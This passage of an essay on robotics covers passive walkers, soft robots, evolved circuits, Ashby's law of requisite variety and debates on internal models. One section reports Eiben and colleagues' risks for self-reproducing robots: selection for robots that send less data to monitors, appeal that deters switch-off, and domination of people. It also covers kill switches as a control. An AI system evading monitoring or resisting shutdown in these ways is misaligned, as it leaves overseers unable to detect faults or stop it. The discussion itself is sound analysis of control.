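which is the same amount however fast the wheel is going. Then the next spoke lands. At that moment the hub is moving at right angles to the old spoke, and the new spoke stands at an angle of 2α to the old one. The ground pushes back along the new spoke and cancels the part of the hub's motion that points along it. The wheel keeps cos 2α of its speed, and therefore cos² 2α of its squared speed. Putting the drop and the impact together gives the step-to-step map:

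$$z_{n+1} = \cos^2(2\alpha)\,(z_n + G)$$

The wheel rolls steadily if z comes out of a step as it went in. Setting both sides equal to z* gives this fixed point:

$$z^* = \frac{\cos^2(2\alpha)}{1-\cos^2(2\alpha)}\,G$$

Subtracting z* from each side of the map shows what happens to an error:

$$z_{n+1} - z^* = \cos^2(2\alpha)\,(z_n - z^*)$$

An eight-spoked wheel has 45 degrees between neighbouring spokes. Since cos² 45° is 0.5, each impact halves the squared speed, so z* equals G and any error in squared speed halves at every step. With 1-metre spokes and an 8-degree slope, z* is 2.09 rad²/s². If a shove raises z to 6.09, which is 4 too high, the next values are 4.09, 3.09 and 2.59. After ten steps the error is 0.004.

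The wheel has no part that measures or corrects its speed. The slope adds a fixed amount of energy per step, while the impact removes a fixed fraction, so a fast wheel slows down and a slow one speeds up. An engineer who knows the slope and the spokes can therefore predict the wheel's speed ten steps from now without knowing how hard it was pushed. But Tedrake points out that motions which converge on the same cycle need not synchronise. Two wheels started with different pushes will end up rolling at the same speed, but their spokes will generally land at different moments.

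The impacts that remove the error also waste energy. A wheel with sixteen spokes instead of eight would waste less, keeping 85 per cent of its squared speed at each impact, but an error would take more than four steps to halve. A wheel with a complete rim would lose no energy to impacts, but it would have no impacts to correct its errors.

### The basin of attraction

All of this assumes that the hub gets over the spoke. Just after an impact the hub is still behind the foot it is about to pass over, and it has to rise before it can fall. It gets past the vertical only if

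$$z > 2\,\frac{g}{l}\,\bigl(1-\cos(\alpha-\gamma)\bigr)$$

The example wheel's threshold speed is 0.62. If it starts downhill at 1.0, it gets over the spoke it is standing on and speeds up towards 2.09. If it starts at 0.5, it falls back onto the spoke behind and rocks between the two spokes, losing energy each time, until it stops.

A motion's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which a machine settles into that motion. *Essentials of Dynamic Walking*, a thesis by Martijn Wisse, applies the idea to two-legged walkers, which fail if they start outside the basin. A walker can fall backward, like the slow wheel, because it lacks the energy to pass over its standing leg. It can also fall forward because its swinging leg does not get in front in time to catch it. The wheel cannot fail this way because it always has another spoke in position.

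Coleman and Ruina (2002), in *Motions of a Rimless Spoked Wheel*, worked out in full which starting motions end in steady rolling and which in stopping. By their condition for steady rolling, the eight-spoked wheel needs a slope of at least about 3.9 degrees. On a shallower slope it always stops, unless it happens to balance on one spoke. Above 22.5 degrees it cannot stand still, because its weight is always in front of the supporting spoke. Between these two slopes, the starting push determines whether it keeps rolling or stops.

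The basins can have surprising shapes. Suppose someone launches the example wheel uphill. At a squared speed of 2, it fails to clear the first spoke and falls back. The impact leaves it with a squared speed of 1, which is enough to carry it over the next spoke downhill and into a steady roll. At 4, it clears one spoke uphill, has 0.96 left, fails at the next, and comes back with 0.48, which is too slow, so it ends up standing. At 6, it clears one spoke and comes back with 0.98, so it rolls. Coleman and Ruina found that these bands keep alternating as the launch speed rises. An engineer can calculate every band, but someone who had tested only 2 and 6 would probably expect the wheel to roll at 4 too.

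### From the wheel to a walker

A walker is harder to analyse than the wheel because its free leg has to swing forward in time for the next step. McGeer described each step by three quantities, the angle of the legs and the turning speed of each leg, and calculated how small errors in them would change from one step to the next. On a 2.5 per cent slope, his machine walked at 0.46 metres per second. He calculated that an error in its overall speed would shrink to 70 per cent at each step. A mismatch between speed and step length would shrink only to 83 per cent and would change sign each time, making long and short steps alternate.

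McGeer's equations predict the gait well, but partly because he adjusted them after seeing how the machine walked. It took its steps more slowly than the equations implied. He suspected friction in the rubber soles, and added enough friction to the equations to make them fit. The amount was credible, but he had no independent way to measure it. Even with this change, the timing of the steps varied less with speed than he had calculated.

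McGeer's machine also needed its supporting leg to start within a narrow range of speeds. Many passive walkers tolerate an error of only a few per cent in this speed, although the free leg's starting speed could vary widely. McGeer adds that people can start one by hand with little or no practice. He also calculated that the machine could typically survive a mid-stride push at the hip about a quarter as large as the push that would topple a similar machine standing with its legs locked. Survivable and unsurvivable pushes came in alternating bands, as with the wheel launched uphill. Wisse, Schwab and colleagues (2005), in *How to Keep From Falling Forward*, found that the simplest walking model is stable but can handle only very small disturbances.

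Quick recovery from small errors and survival of large ones are different properties. McGeer found that walkers with large curved feet recovered from small errors slowly, but withstood pushes better than walkers with small feet. He suggested that a practical designer might accept a slightly unstable gait, and correct it with weak active control, to make the machine harder to knock over. Judging safety by how fast the gait settles would therefore lead a designer to choose feet that make the walker easier to knock over.

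The gait also depends on small details of the body. A little friction in the hip eliminates it, so McGeer used ball bearings. Moving the legs' centre of mass forwards or backwards by a few millimetres noticeably changed how the machine felt to start. Designers of passive walkers make these adjustments by altering the hardware rather than the parameters of a program.

### Adding small motors

A passive walker needs a slope to keep moving. *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots, built at Cornell University, Delft University of Technology and MIT, that walked on level ground using small motors or air-driven muscles. The Cornell robot's hip swung freely. When one foot was about to land, a switch started a program that released a spring in the other ankle, and the spring pushed the robot forward. The whole program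 had 68 lines of code, and the processor received about 20 bits of information per step.

Engineers compare the energy use of machines of different sizes by their cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by weight times distance travelled. Collins and colleagues give it both for total energy and for the mechanical work of the motors or muscles alone. They compare their robots with a person and with Honda's humanoid Asimo, whose controller constantly regulated its joint angles. The Asimo figures are their estimates.

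| Walker | Cost, total energy | Cost, mechanical work only |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | at least 0.02 (estimate) |
| Asimo | 3.2 | 1.6 |

The Cornell robot used about a sixteenth as much energy as Asimo per unit of weight and distance. The Delft and MIT robots used more than Asimo by the same measure. Delft's lost most of its energy in reducing the pressure of its gas supply, and MIT's carried a powerful computer on a light body that walked slowly. Mechanical work is a fairer measure of the body's design, and on that the Cornell and Delft robots did far better than Asimo. But Asimo could do much more than walk in a straight line, and a robot with only one job can save energy in ways that a versatile one cannot.

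Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the Cornell robot "has only one capability, walking forward". Its mechanics determined its speed and path, and it could not turn, change gait or stop on command. When it was best tuned, about 30 per cent of attempts succeeded. Most failures happened at launch, when the person starting it did not give it the right initial motion and the swinging foot scuffed the floor. Once it was walking, it tended to drift until it walked off its narrow table or into a wall. The team tried feet of several shapes and stiffnesses, and only one led to successful walking. The MIT robot could start, stop and steer, but it had two motors in each ankle and a controller that learned to use them.

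The Delft robot balanced sideways purely mechanically. Its ankles worked like the axles of a skateboard, so when the robot leaned to one side, it steered to that side, as a cyclist turns into a fall. This helps only if the robot is moving forward fast enough, which is one reason stopping a balancing robot can be dangerous.

### Soft bodies and the word "computation"

Many researchers call what these bodies do morphological computation. The survey *Embodying Physical Computing into Soft Robots* (2025) defines this as the idea that a robot's shape, deformation and dynamics can perform part of the "computation" needed for control. *System 0/1/2/3* (2025) gives the passive walker and the soft gripper as well-known examples. The fingers of a soft gripper bend until they fit the object, so one command to close can serve for a pear and a screwdriver, whereas a rigid hand needs a controller to place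 each finger.

The roboticist Matej Hoffmann argues in *The body is not there to compute* (2025) that talk of shifting computation from controller to body is only a metaphor. In his view, a passive walker moves according to physics, and if that counts as computation, so does every other physical process. He prefers to say that a good body makes control easier. Some researchers have built bodies that compute in a stricter sense, such as a soft, octopus-like arm whose movements reproduce the behaviour of chosen mathematical systems, but Hoffmann regards these as demonstrations with little practical use so far.

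Hoffmann is right that "computation" is the wrong word. *Embodying Physical Computing into Soft Robots* requires a physical computer to have some means of encoding, decoding and programming, and a rimless wheel has none of these. But the engineering claim still holds. If the body produces the right motion by itself, the designer does not have to write a program for it, and the robot does not need the sensors and processor to run one.

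A soft robot's body can coordinate its limbs without computation. *Physical synchronization of soft self-oscillating limbs for fast and autonomous locomotion* (Comoretto, Schomaker and Overvelde, 2024) describes a hopping robot whose limbs are soft tubes, each bent back on itself so that it kinks. A steady stream of air builds up pressure behind the kink until the kink travels along the tube and a new one forms behind it. This makes the tube kick about a hundred times a second. Two limbs joined by connecting tubes shorter than 12 centimetres kicked together. With longer tubes they kicked alternately, and at about 12 centimetres they kept switching between the two patterns. A designer can therefore choose the pattern by changing the length of the connecting tubes, and can predict it well except near 12 centimetres.

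Another version weighs 77 grams and has two larger, slower limbs, each with its own battery-powered pump. No wire or air tube coordinates them. If someone holds the robot upside down, the limbs kick out of time. On the ground, each limb's push on the floor triggers the other limb, and the robot hops along at 18 centimetres per second. In water, the limbs start kicking alternately within seconds, and the robot swims. The researchers traced the alternating kicks to the robot's side-to-side swaying, since the limbs lost their rhythm when somebody held the body still.

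This robot changes its gait to suit its surroundings without detecting what they are, and anyone who has seen it tested can predict which gait it will use on land or in water. Its direction is much less predictable. When it hits an obstacle, the contact upsets the rhythm of its limbs and the robot turns on the spot. It escaped from a U-shaped enclosure through a series of random turns. An observer could reasonably have predicted that it would get out, but not which way it would be facing. Comoretto and colleagues concluded that it still needed sensing to direct its movement. They added two light sensors, each wired to the pump on the opposite side, and the robot then followed a person carrying a lamp.

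Designers cannot yet derive such robots from a specification. Milana, Della Santina and colleagues (2025), in *Physical control*, review soft machines that produce rhythms, sequences and reactions without a microcontroller, including one that plays a tune on a piano as a single air pressure changes. They report that the field has no unifying way to model these machines and that designers rely on empirical methods, which limits how complex the machines can be. The lack of a shared model also makes their behaviour hard to predict. A designer can use a few lines of algebra to work out what the rimless wheel will do after any starting push, but may have to build a new soft robot to see how it behaves.

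### Commanding a soft body

Engineers often object that softness makes a robot hard to command precisely. In a rigid arm with six joints, the six joint angles determine where the hand is. A soft arm can bend anywhere along its length, so its shape has infinitely many degrees of freedom. *Adaptive event-triggered robust tracking control of soft robots* (2025) calls an accurate model of a soft robot "extremely difficult" to formulate. Controllers often treat the arm as a chain of a few segments, each with constant curvature, which makes the calculation manageable but introduces errors. The weight of an object in the gripper also bends the arm, so the same command can put the hand in different places.

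One remedy is to let the robot stiffen itself when it needs precision. *Real-Time Compliance and Position Control of a Hyper-redundant Soft Robotic Arm* (2026) reports that existing designs tend to be heavier, less precise and able to carry less. Some press layers of material together to stiffen a link, but a large load can make the layers slip and not slide back, after which the same command no longer produces the same stiffness. Another remedy is to combine soft actuators with rigid links. *Unified Manipulability and Compliance Analysis of Modular Soft-Rigid Hybrid Fingers* (2025) recommends this for hands, because soft fingers grasp adaptively but are limited in precision tasks.

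Recent work has weakened the objection by showing that soft robots can be accurate and fast. *Shape-Interpretable Visual Self-Modeling Enables Geometry-Aware Continuum Robot Control* (2026) reports a flexible robot whose position error along two axes averaged about 3 millimetres, or 1 per cent of its length, and reached at most 6 millimetres. The robot could also bend away from a moving obstacle while keeping its tip in place. *Reconciling distributed compliance with high-performance control in continuum soft robotics* (2026) describes an arm that is soft along its whole length and performs tasks faster than any comparable arm on record.

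Both robots, however, achieve this with computation, which the passive walker did without. One uses camera images to model its own shape, and the other combines a mathematical model of a bending arm with a controller that keeps correcting it. Both models represent the robot's body, so they are not evidence that a robot needs a complete model of its surroundings. They do show that a body saves computation mainly on the motions it was built to produce. Making the same body perform other motions precisely can take more computation than a rigid body would need.

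There is also a theoretical case for compliance, though it is still limited. *Softness is Something You also Need! Why Compliance Helps Control* (Bonsignorio, Barletta and colleagues, 2026) compares a rigid passive walker with one that has a springy joint, giving both the same limit on total energy. If every permitted state is equally likely, the walking motion holds on average half of this maximum in the rigid walker and a third in the springy one, because the spring holds some of the energy. The spring therefore makes high-energy walking states less likely, but does not change the range of possible walking states. The assumption that all states are equally likely is made for convenience, and real walkers spend most of their time near their usual gait. The calculation does not show that a springy walker recovers from larger pushes.

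Designers have a good deal of control over a self-stabilising body before it runs, but an operator has little once it is running. Within the basin of attraction, errors die out without any sensor or program that could fail. But because the designer has fixed the response in advance, making a passive walker go faster means tilting the ramp or rebuilding the legs. An operator can't signal it to stop, because it has no receiver. Edoardo Milana, first author on *Physical control*, told the University of Freiburg that better bodies can achieve a lot, but that robotics will still need software and microcontrollers. The light-following hopper is a modest compromise between built-in behaviour and outside control. Its limbs and the floor produce the hopping, and a person steers it with a lamp.

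## Why adaptive robots are hard to predict, and when adaptation helps

Allen and the soft hopper both coped with surroundings that nobody had arranged for them, and nobody could have predicted which way either would turn. The writer Kevin Kelly drew a general rule from such cases in *Out of Control* (1994). He contrasts clockwork systems, in which each part drives the next in a fixed sequence, with swarms, such as a hive of bees, in which many units act at once. Each unit in a swarm follows its own rules and responds to its neighbours, and none is in charge. According to Kelly, a clockwork system can adjust to changes its designer foresaw, but only a swarm can adjust to new ones.

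In exchange, people lose much of their ability to control, predict or understand the system. Kelly compares guiding a swarm to driving sheep with a dog, since the shepherd can apply force at a few points but cannot place each animal. In his strongest wording, "Wherever the word 'emergent' appears, there disappears human control." Surprises that are fun in a video game would be a national emergency in air-traffic control. And because the units affect one another, nobody can be sure what set off a particular event.

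Kelly recommended "clockware" for jobs that require control and "swarmware" for jobs that require adaptability, and expected most machines to be hybrids. He bet that builders of autonomous robots would give up some potential adaptability to stop the robots from going off on their own.

Kelly states the rule too strongly. A thermostat adapts to the weather without being a swarm. The distance Tom and Jerry kept from the people they followed was emergent, yet their designers could have changed it by adjusting the range at which the front sensor responded. Kelly argues mostly by analogy with living things and economies, which are unpredictable for several reasons, some of which have little to do with adaptivity.

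### Small differences, surroundings and crowds

Some machines magnify small differences even without adapting. Suppose a robot follows a fixed rule of driving in straight lines and bouncing off round posts, and each bounce triples any error in its predicted position. If an observer knows the starting position to within a millimetre, the error passes a metre at the seventh bounce, because 3⁷ is 2,187. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more accurately delays this by only about six bounces. With the rimless wheel, by contrast, prediction errors shrank at every step.

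A simple machine can also follow a complicated path because its surroundings are complicated. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg explored this in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments about carts. Cosma Shalizi notes in a review that all the carts could be built, and that people had built very similar machines in the 1940s and 1950s.

One of the carts has two light sensors at the front and a separate motor for each rear wheel. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, and brighter light means more speed, a lamp on the left makes the left wheel turn faster. The cart then turns right, away from the lamp. Crossing the two wires makes it turn towards the lamp and speed up as it gets closer. Braitenberg called the first behaviour fear and the second aggression, although the only difference is which motor each sensor drives.

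Now suppose the wires are uncrossed again, but light slows the motors. A lamp on the left slows the left wheel, so this cart also turns towards the lamp, but it loses speed on the way and can stop in front of it. An observer who saw only the first turn could not tell whether the cart would stop or hit the lamp. *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*, a set of course notes from Brown University, explains that several different machines can produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone does not reveal the mechanism.

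The hobbyist page *Braitenberg Vehicles* explains Braitenberg's "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention" as meaning that guessing a machine's internal structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that behaves that way. Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015) quotes Braitenberg's remark that people tend to overestimate a mechanism's complexity when they analyse it. People who watched Herbert similarly credited it with plans and maps.

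This kind of unpredictability depends on what the observer knows. Someone who knew the wiring diagram and the positions of the lamps could calculate where each cart would go. Publishing a robot's design can therefore make the robot more predictable without making it less adaptive.

Interaction between robots can make them hard to predict in ways that a single robot's wiring diagram does not show. For example, thirty-one delivery robots might travel in single file along a corridor at 0.8 metres per second, each slowing by 10 per cent more than the one in front. If the leader slows by 0.05 metres per second, the tenth robot behind it should slow by about 0.13, which nobody would notice. The thirtieth would have to slow by 0.87, which is more than its whole speed, so it stops. Testing one robot, or a pair, would not have revealed the problem.

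The jam is emergent because no robot has a rule for producing it, but an engineer can predict it from a single number. If each robot slowed by 10 per cent less than the one in front, the disturbance would shrink to 0.002 metres per second by the end of the line. Kelly is right that causes are hard to trace when units affect one another in circles. Proving what a whole swarm will do also takes special methods, but having many units does not by itself make a system unpredictable.

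### A circuit that nobody designed

An engineer who assembles a machine part by part usually knows what each part is for, but an automated search can produce a working machine without anyone knowing this. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a genetic algorithm to search for a circuit that would distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidate designs and breeds the next generation from the better ones, with random changes. Each design was a string of 1,800 bits, which set what each of 100 cells in a corner of a reconfigurable chip did and where it sent its signals.

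The circuit had no clock, and each cell passed on a signal within a few nanoseconds, whereas one tone repeated every tenth of a millisecond and the other every millisecond. Many people thought the task was impossible. The algorithm started with fifty random strings and tested each on the real chip with ten half-second bursts of tone in random order. A design scored well if its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best of the first fifty produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output, and by about generation 4,100 the last visible faults had gone. The run took two to three weeks.

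Thompson then fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value to find out which ones mattered. The circuit needed only 32. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing one of them severely degraded the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that they affected neighbouring cells through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. Chip designers try to keep such effects from influencing a circuit's behaviour, but the search scored circuits only on their output, so designs that relied on these effects could score just as well.

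That dependence made the circuit sensitive to conditions that an ordinary digital circuit would tolerate. During the search, the chip's temperature had stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2°C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady. When he loaded the same design into another corner of the chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent.

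These failures were partial. In the second case, another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new corner, and 100 more generations of search restored perfect performance. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that designs tied to one chip would score badly. Engineers could then trust the result over a wider range of conditions, though Thompson acknowledged that nobody could test every combination.

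*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports the same problem in circuits evolved to oscillate at a chosen frequency, which were also sensitive to temperature and to the particular piece of silicon. These circuits passed the test without doing quite what the experimenters wanted. They met their target by aliasing one of its harmonics, which apparently means that the scoring counted a multiple of the target frequency as the target itself.

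Researchers who later probed the tone circuit never fully explained how it measured time. Its internal signals seemed to be inactive during each input pulse, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, the output reflected how long the pulse had lasted. The researchers did find that every pulse forced the circuit back into the same stable state, so it was very unlikely to drift into new behaviour after months of use. They could predict this without understanding the mechanism, which weakens Kelly's link between understanding a system and predicting it.

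The tone circuit's configuration was fixed, so it did not adapt while it ran. It was hard to predict in new conditions because Thompson had produced it by search. A robot designed this way could have the same problem even if it never learned after it was built.

### Robots that change after release

If a robot keeps learning or evolving during use, its earlier test results may no longer apply. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case, a population of physical robots that reproduce. Each robot has a digital specification that serves as DNA. Software combines the specifications of two parents, or randomly alters that of one, and an automated workshop builds the offspring from 3D-printed parts and stock components such as motors and batteries. Robots that work well get more offspring. A few laboratories had automated parts of this process by 2021, and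 Eiben and colleagues expected the first more or less autonomous versions within a decade. The robots are intended for places people cannot easily reach, such as deep mines or other planets.

In second-order engineering, people build a system that builds the robots. The engineers choose the parts, the rules for combining specifications and the test of success. The resulting robots also depend on chance over many generations, and an old feature may come to serve a new purpose. A safety test of one generation therefore provides only limited evidence about the next.

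Eiben and colleagues name three risks. Robots might multiply until they use up space, energy or materials. Selection for one task might favour harmful ways of doing it, such as cutting up car tyres to get rubber. Robots might also become so much more capable than people that they end up controlling how people live, even if they do so benevolently.

The paper argues from how evolution works and reports no experiment. Domination is the most speculative risk it describes. The second risk, maladaptation, has better support, since the evolved oscillators had already met a target in a way their experimenters did not intend. Maladaptation also requires very little intelligence. Eiben and colleagues point out that robots with an animal's abilities could do serious harm through their bodies and numbers.

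Their main proposal is that robots should be able to reproduce only in a central facility, where staff could count them, test each new one and halt production with a "kill switch". This would make the growth in their number predictable, even if nobody could foresee what the new robots would look like. Ten robots that doubled in number every week would become about 670 million in half a year, while a facility that built at most five a day could add no more than 910.

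They also propose using simulations to forecast how the robots will evolve. They concede that accurate forecasts are not possible at present and may always be limited, but note that weather forecasts are useful without being exact. They also suggest giving robots built-in goals, such as not trying to reproduce outside the facility. Mutation could remove such a goal, so the facility would have to check that each new robot still had it.

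Selection might also weaken the controls. If some robots happened to send less data to their monitors, and their faults went unnoticed as a result, their specifications would spread without any robot intending it. Eiben and colleagues suggest fitting every robot with a data recorder like those in aircraft. A harder case is a robot whose big eyes or pleasant sounds make people reluctant to switch it off. Eiben and colleagues also ask who would be responsible for behaviour that appeared generations after anyone made a design decision.

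Relying on a central facility can slow adaptation. A population of robots on another planet could adapt faster if it could reproduce wherever it worked, without returning to one site for inspection. Eiben and colleagues are thus recommending the trade-off that Kelly expected, in which people give up some adaptability to keep control.

### How varied action can make a result predictable

In the 1950s Ashby worked out the law of requisite variety, which states a limit on what any regulator can achieve. It is the best test of the supposed trade-off between varied action and predictable results, because it covers both in one formula.

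Suppose a robot at the end of a conveyor packs parts that arrive in any of eight orientations, 45 degrees apart and all equally likely. It can turn each part before putting it in the box. The arriving orientation is the disturbance, the turn is the response, and the orientation in the box is the outcome. If the robot never turns a part, there are eight possible outcomes.

If the robot can only leave a part alone or turn it back by 45 degrees, it can reduce the eight arriving orientations to four at best. Each action brings only one arriving orientation to any given final orientation, so two actions can bring at most two to the same one. With eight different turns to choose from, the robot can pack every part facing the same way.

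Ashby's general statement uses logarithms. Write H for uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss and eight equally likely possibilities make three bits. If D is the disturbance, R the response and O the outcome, then

$$H(O) \ge H(D) - H(R)$$

This inequality holds if any single response, used every time, would leave the outcome at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The packing robot meets this condition because turning every part by the same amount still leaves eight possible orientations. The inequality gives only the least possible uncertainty, and to reach it the robot must detect each disturbance and choose the right response. The table shows what the packing robot can achieve if it does.

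| Turns available | Uncertainty about the next turn | Final orientations | Uncertainty about the final orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 8 | 3 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 4 | 2 bits |
| 4 | 2 bits | 2 | 1 bit |
| 8 | 3 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

An observer who watches only the arm would find the top-row robot perfectly predictable and the bottom-row robot the hardest to predict, but a customer who opens the boxes would rank them the other way round. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on Ashby's principle, calls it somewhat counterintuitive that a regulator needs a large variety of actions to ensure a small variety of outcomes.

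The variation has to follow the disturbance, however. Ashby's fuller version adds a term for the uncertainty that remains about the response when the disturbance is already known:

$$H(O) \ge H(D) + H(R \mid D) - H(R)$$

If the robot's camera fails and the robot chooses among eight turns at random, knowing how a part arrived doesn't help predict the turn. H(R | D) and H(R) are then both three bits, so they cancel out and leave the full three bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The arm's movements vary as much as before but achieve nothing. Varied behaviour is therefore evidence of adaptivity only if it matches something in the robot's surroundings.

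A body can passively absorb some of the disturbance. If the parts are square, a quarter turn makes no visible difference, so the eight arriving orientations amount to only two, and two turns are enough to pack every part the same way. The page on Ashby's principle subtracts a constant, K, for this kind of buffering. For the square parts, K is two bits. The shape therefore removes two of the three bits of disturbance, and the robot's choice of turn removes the third. The rimless wheel, which had no responses to choose from, relied entirely on buffering.

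Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects that the law is a limited tautology that cannot be assumed to apply generally, and that relying on it may lead designers to miss good controllers. Ashby would have accepted part of this, since he held that the law did not depend on experiment. It is a theorem about tables of disturbances and responses, and only measurement can show whether a real robot fits its assumptions. A theorem is enough for the argument about predictability, because Kelly's rule and the claim in *Embodied Cognitive Science* are both general, and one clear case in which more varied action makes the result more certain refutes them as general claims.

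### Brooks and Flynn on reliability

In *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control*, Brooks and Flynn (1989) applied a similar idea to space exploration. They proposed replacing large planetary rovers with many small ones, each weighing 1 or 2 kilograms and taking no instructions from Earth. They wrote that "total autonomy actually increases mission reliability."

One of their reasons was the delay in controlling a rover from Earth. They planned a successor to Genghis that would travel at about 3 kilometres per hour. If signals took five minutes each way, the rover would cover 500 metres before a correction arrived. A controller on board can measure the force on a leg and adjust it at once. In Ashby's terms, an operator on Earth may have many possible responses, but they arrive too late to counter the disturbance.

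Genghis, for example, kept swinging a stuck leg until it came free, and if its body tipped, another behaviour adjusted the stiffness of the legs carrying the weight. Brooks and Flynn add that a small robot falls less far when it misses its footing. They had given up predicting Genghis's footsteps and relied on it to keep walking.

They also expected autonomy to make the rovers simpler, since a rover that receives no commands needs less communications equipment and no staff on Earth to stay in contact with it. The rovers would be cheap enough for a mission to send many. If twenty rovers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least five survive is 99.4 per cent, although nobody can predict which ones. Under these assumptions, planners could rely on the group more than on a single rover that was 95 per cent reliable.

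The weak point is the assumption that the rovers fail independently. Mass-produced rovers with the same program could all have the same fault. If there were a 5 per cent chance that a shared fault would disable the whole group, the chance of at least five survivors would fall to about 94.5 per cent, slightly worse than for the single rover. Brooks and Flynn were also extrapolating from robots that had walked around a laboratory, and admitted that it took "a small leap of faith" to imagine them on other planets.

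Even if Brooks and Flynn were right about reliability, their proposal gives up a good deal of control. They also imagined robots the size of a computer chip that could send signals to an orbiting spacecraft but not receive any. People could not call one back or steer it away from a site they had decided to protect. Losing that control may be acceptable on an empty planet if it yields more data, but it would not be in a hospital corridor, however reliably the robots delivered the medicine.

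### Which version of the trade-off survives

Rearranging Ashby's simpler inequality and including the buffering term gives the version of the trade-off that survives:

$$H(R) + H(O) \ge H(D) - K$$

Any uncertainty that the body and surroundings do not absorb must appear in the robot's actions or its results. To get a steadier result from the same body in the same surroundings, a designer must let the actions vary more. Adaptivity therefore makes the robot's path harder to predict, but it can make the outcome easier to predict.

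An adaptive robot's path is hardest to predict for people who cannot see what the robot is responding to. A worker who knew the packing robot's rule and saw how each part arrived could predict every turn. Displaying what a robot has sensed can therefore make its path easier to predict without restricting the robot.

A robot can reliably produce the right result and still be dangerous. The packing robot with eight turns sometimes has to swing a part through 180 degrees, which the robot with two turns never does. Every box comes out right, but the arm may sweep through the place where somebody is standing. Eiben's tyre-cutting robots are a more extreme example, because they could complete their assigned task perfectly and still cause harm. An outcome prediction covers only the quantities it specifies, so people who rely on one have to specify the harms they want to avoid as well as the result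 they want.

Preventing the harm may make the result less certain. Suppose a mechanical stop limits the packing robot to turns of 90 degrees in either direction. It can now make five different turns instead of eight, so at least two final orientations remain, and some boxes will hold parts that face the wrong way. Kelly's bet describes this choice. The designer can avoid the loss of certainty by changing the job to use parts that look the same after half a turn, because the two remaining orientations are then identical.

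Robots that change their own rules are harder to predict. Ashby's inequality still applies to them at each moment, but it does not guarantee that next month's rule will respond to disturbances as well as today's, or hold the same quantity steady. Confidence in the outcome has to come from repeated testing or from a limit that learning cannot alter. For example, the stop on the packing robot's arm would still block turns of more than 90 degrees after the robot had learned a new way of packing.

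## Whether capable agents can do without an internal model

Allen, Genghis and the packing robot all respond to what their sensors detect at the time. People also want robots to deal with things the sensors cannot detect, such as a room on another floor or the number of guests coming to tea. These tasks are the hardest test of Brooks's claim that a robot can act competently without a complete representation of the world, and his critics soon focused on them.

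### Absent and abstract things

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, replied to Brooks in the same volume of *Artificial Intelligence*. Kirsh agreed that perception can control a surprising amount of behaviour without reasoning, and gave the example of a jigsaw puzzle. The player has no need to look ahead, because enough clues are visible and a piece that fits now will never block a later one. A player who cannot tell which of five similar pieces belongs in a gap can try one and see where it fails to fit.

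Kirsh argued that much of human life requires more than reacting to immediate surroundings. People predict what others will do and take precautions against dangers they cannot yet see. They follow recipes and advice given from someone else's point of view. They work out how to make room in a refrigerator for a new pot, and they talk and play music without anything in front of them determining what comes next. Even making tea involves some of this. A robot like Brooks's might pour and stir, but somebody has to know how many people are coming and put out enough cups. Whoever arranges the tray has to consider what else will go on it and how steady it must be on the way to the parlour.

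Kirsh also noticed that Brooks's robots were full of wires whose signals varied with things in the world. If that counts as representation, Brooks used representations too. Kirsh thought the robots lacked concepts, which an agent can recombine and apply to new cases. A hand controller that responds to the red streak on a drink can is no help with a coffee cup, but an agent with a concept of a graspable object can use the same skill on both. Kirsh concluded that any plausible household robot would have to use symbolic representations "at least sometimes".

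The tea example shows that a robot sometimes needs information it cannot currently sense, but not that it needs a complete representation. To lay out cups, it needs to know the number of guests but not the colour of the curtains. The conclusion that the representations must be symbolic also has less support. Kirsh allowed that a machine might have concepts without containing anything people could identify as symbols, and that simple state machines could anticipate simple futures. Toto, for instance, could reach landmarks that were out of sight.

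The philosophers Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, call a task "representation-hungry" if it concerns something absent or abstract. Something absent, such as tomorrow morning's coffee, sends the agent no usable signal. Something is abstract in this sense if its signals have too little in common for the agent to rely on directly, as with the pope's belongings. A ring and a robe look nothing alike, and neither carries a signal that marks it as the pope's. Clark and Toribio also describe macaques that avoid fighting any monkey they have seen grooming a high-ranking female, who might come to its aid. The macaques keep avoiding that monkey long after the grooming has ended, so something in them presumably preserves what they saw.

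Clark and Toribio objected that Brooks's supporters were generalising from robots whose surroundings always supplied a suitable signal. This fairly described most robots of the time, but Clark and Toribio did not claim to have proved that representations are necessary.

Defenders of the situated view reply that surroundings often carry information about absent things as well. In *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, Facchin imagines a woman who lands at Malpensa airport and wants to see Milan's cathedral, about 60 kilometres away. She has never been to the city, so she has no map of it in her head. She follows signs to the train, changes to the yellow metro line, counts three stops and climbs the stairs to find the cathedral in front of her. Whenever she is unsure, she can look at a wall map, check her phone or ask somebody.

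Facchin is right that Benedetta does not necessarily need representations just because her task concerns something absent, and does not claim that she has none. But she still has to remember where she is going and how many stops have passed, because she may not be able to work these out from her surroundings. She also depends on maps and signs that other people made. A robot exploring an abandoned mine would find none, and would have to store the information itself or leave marks as it went.

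Because Benedetta relies on signs, anyone who can read them can roughly predict where she will go, and anyone who can move them can send her somewhere else.

### What Richens and colleagues proved

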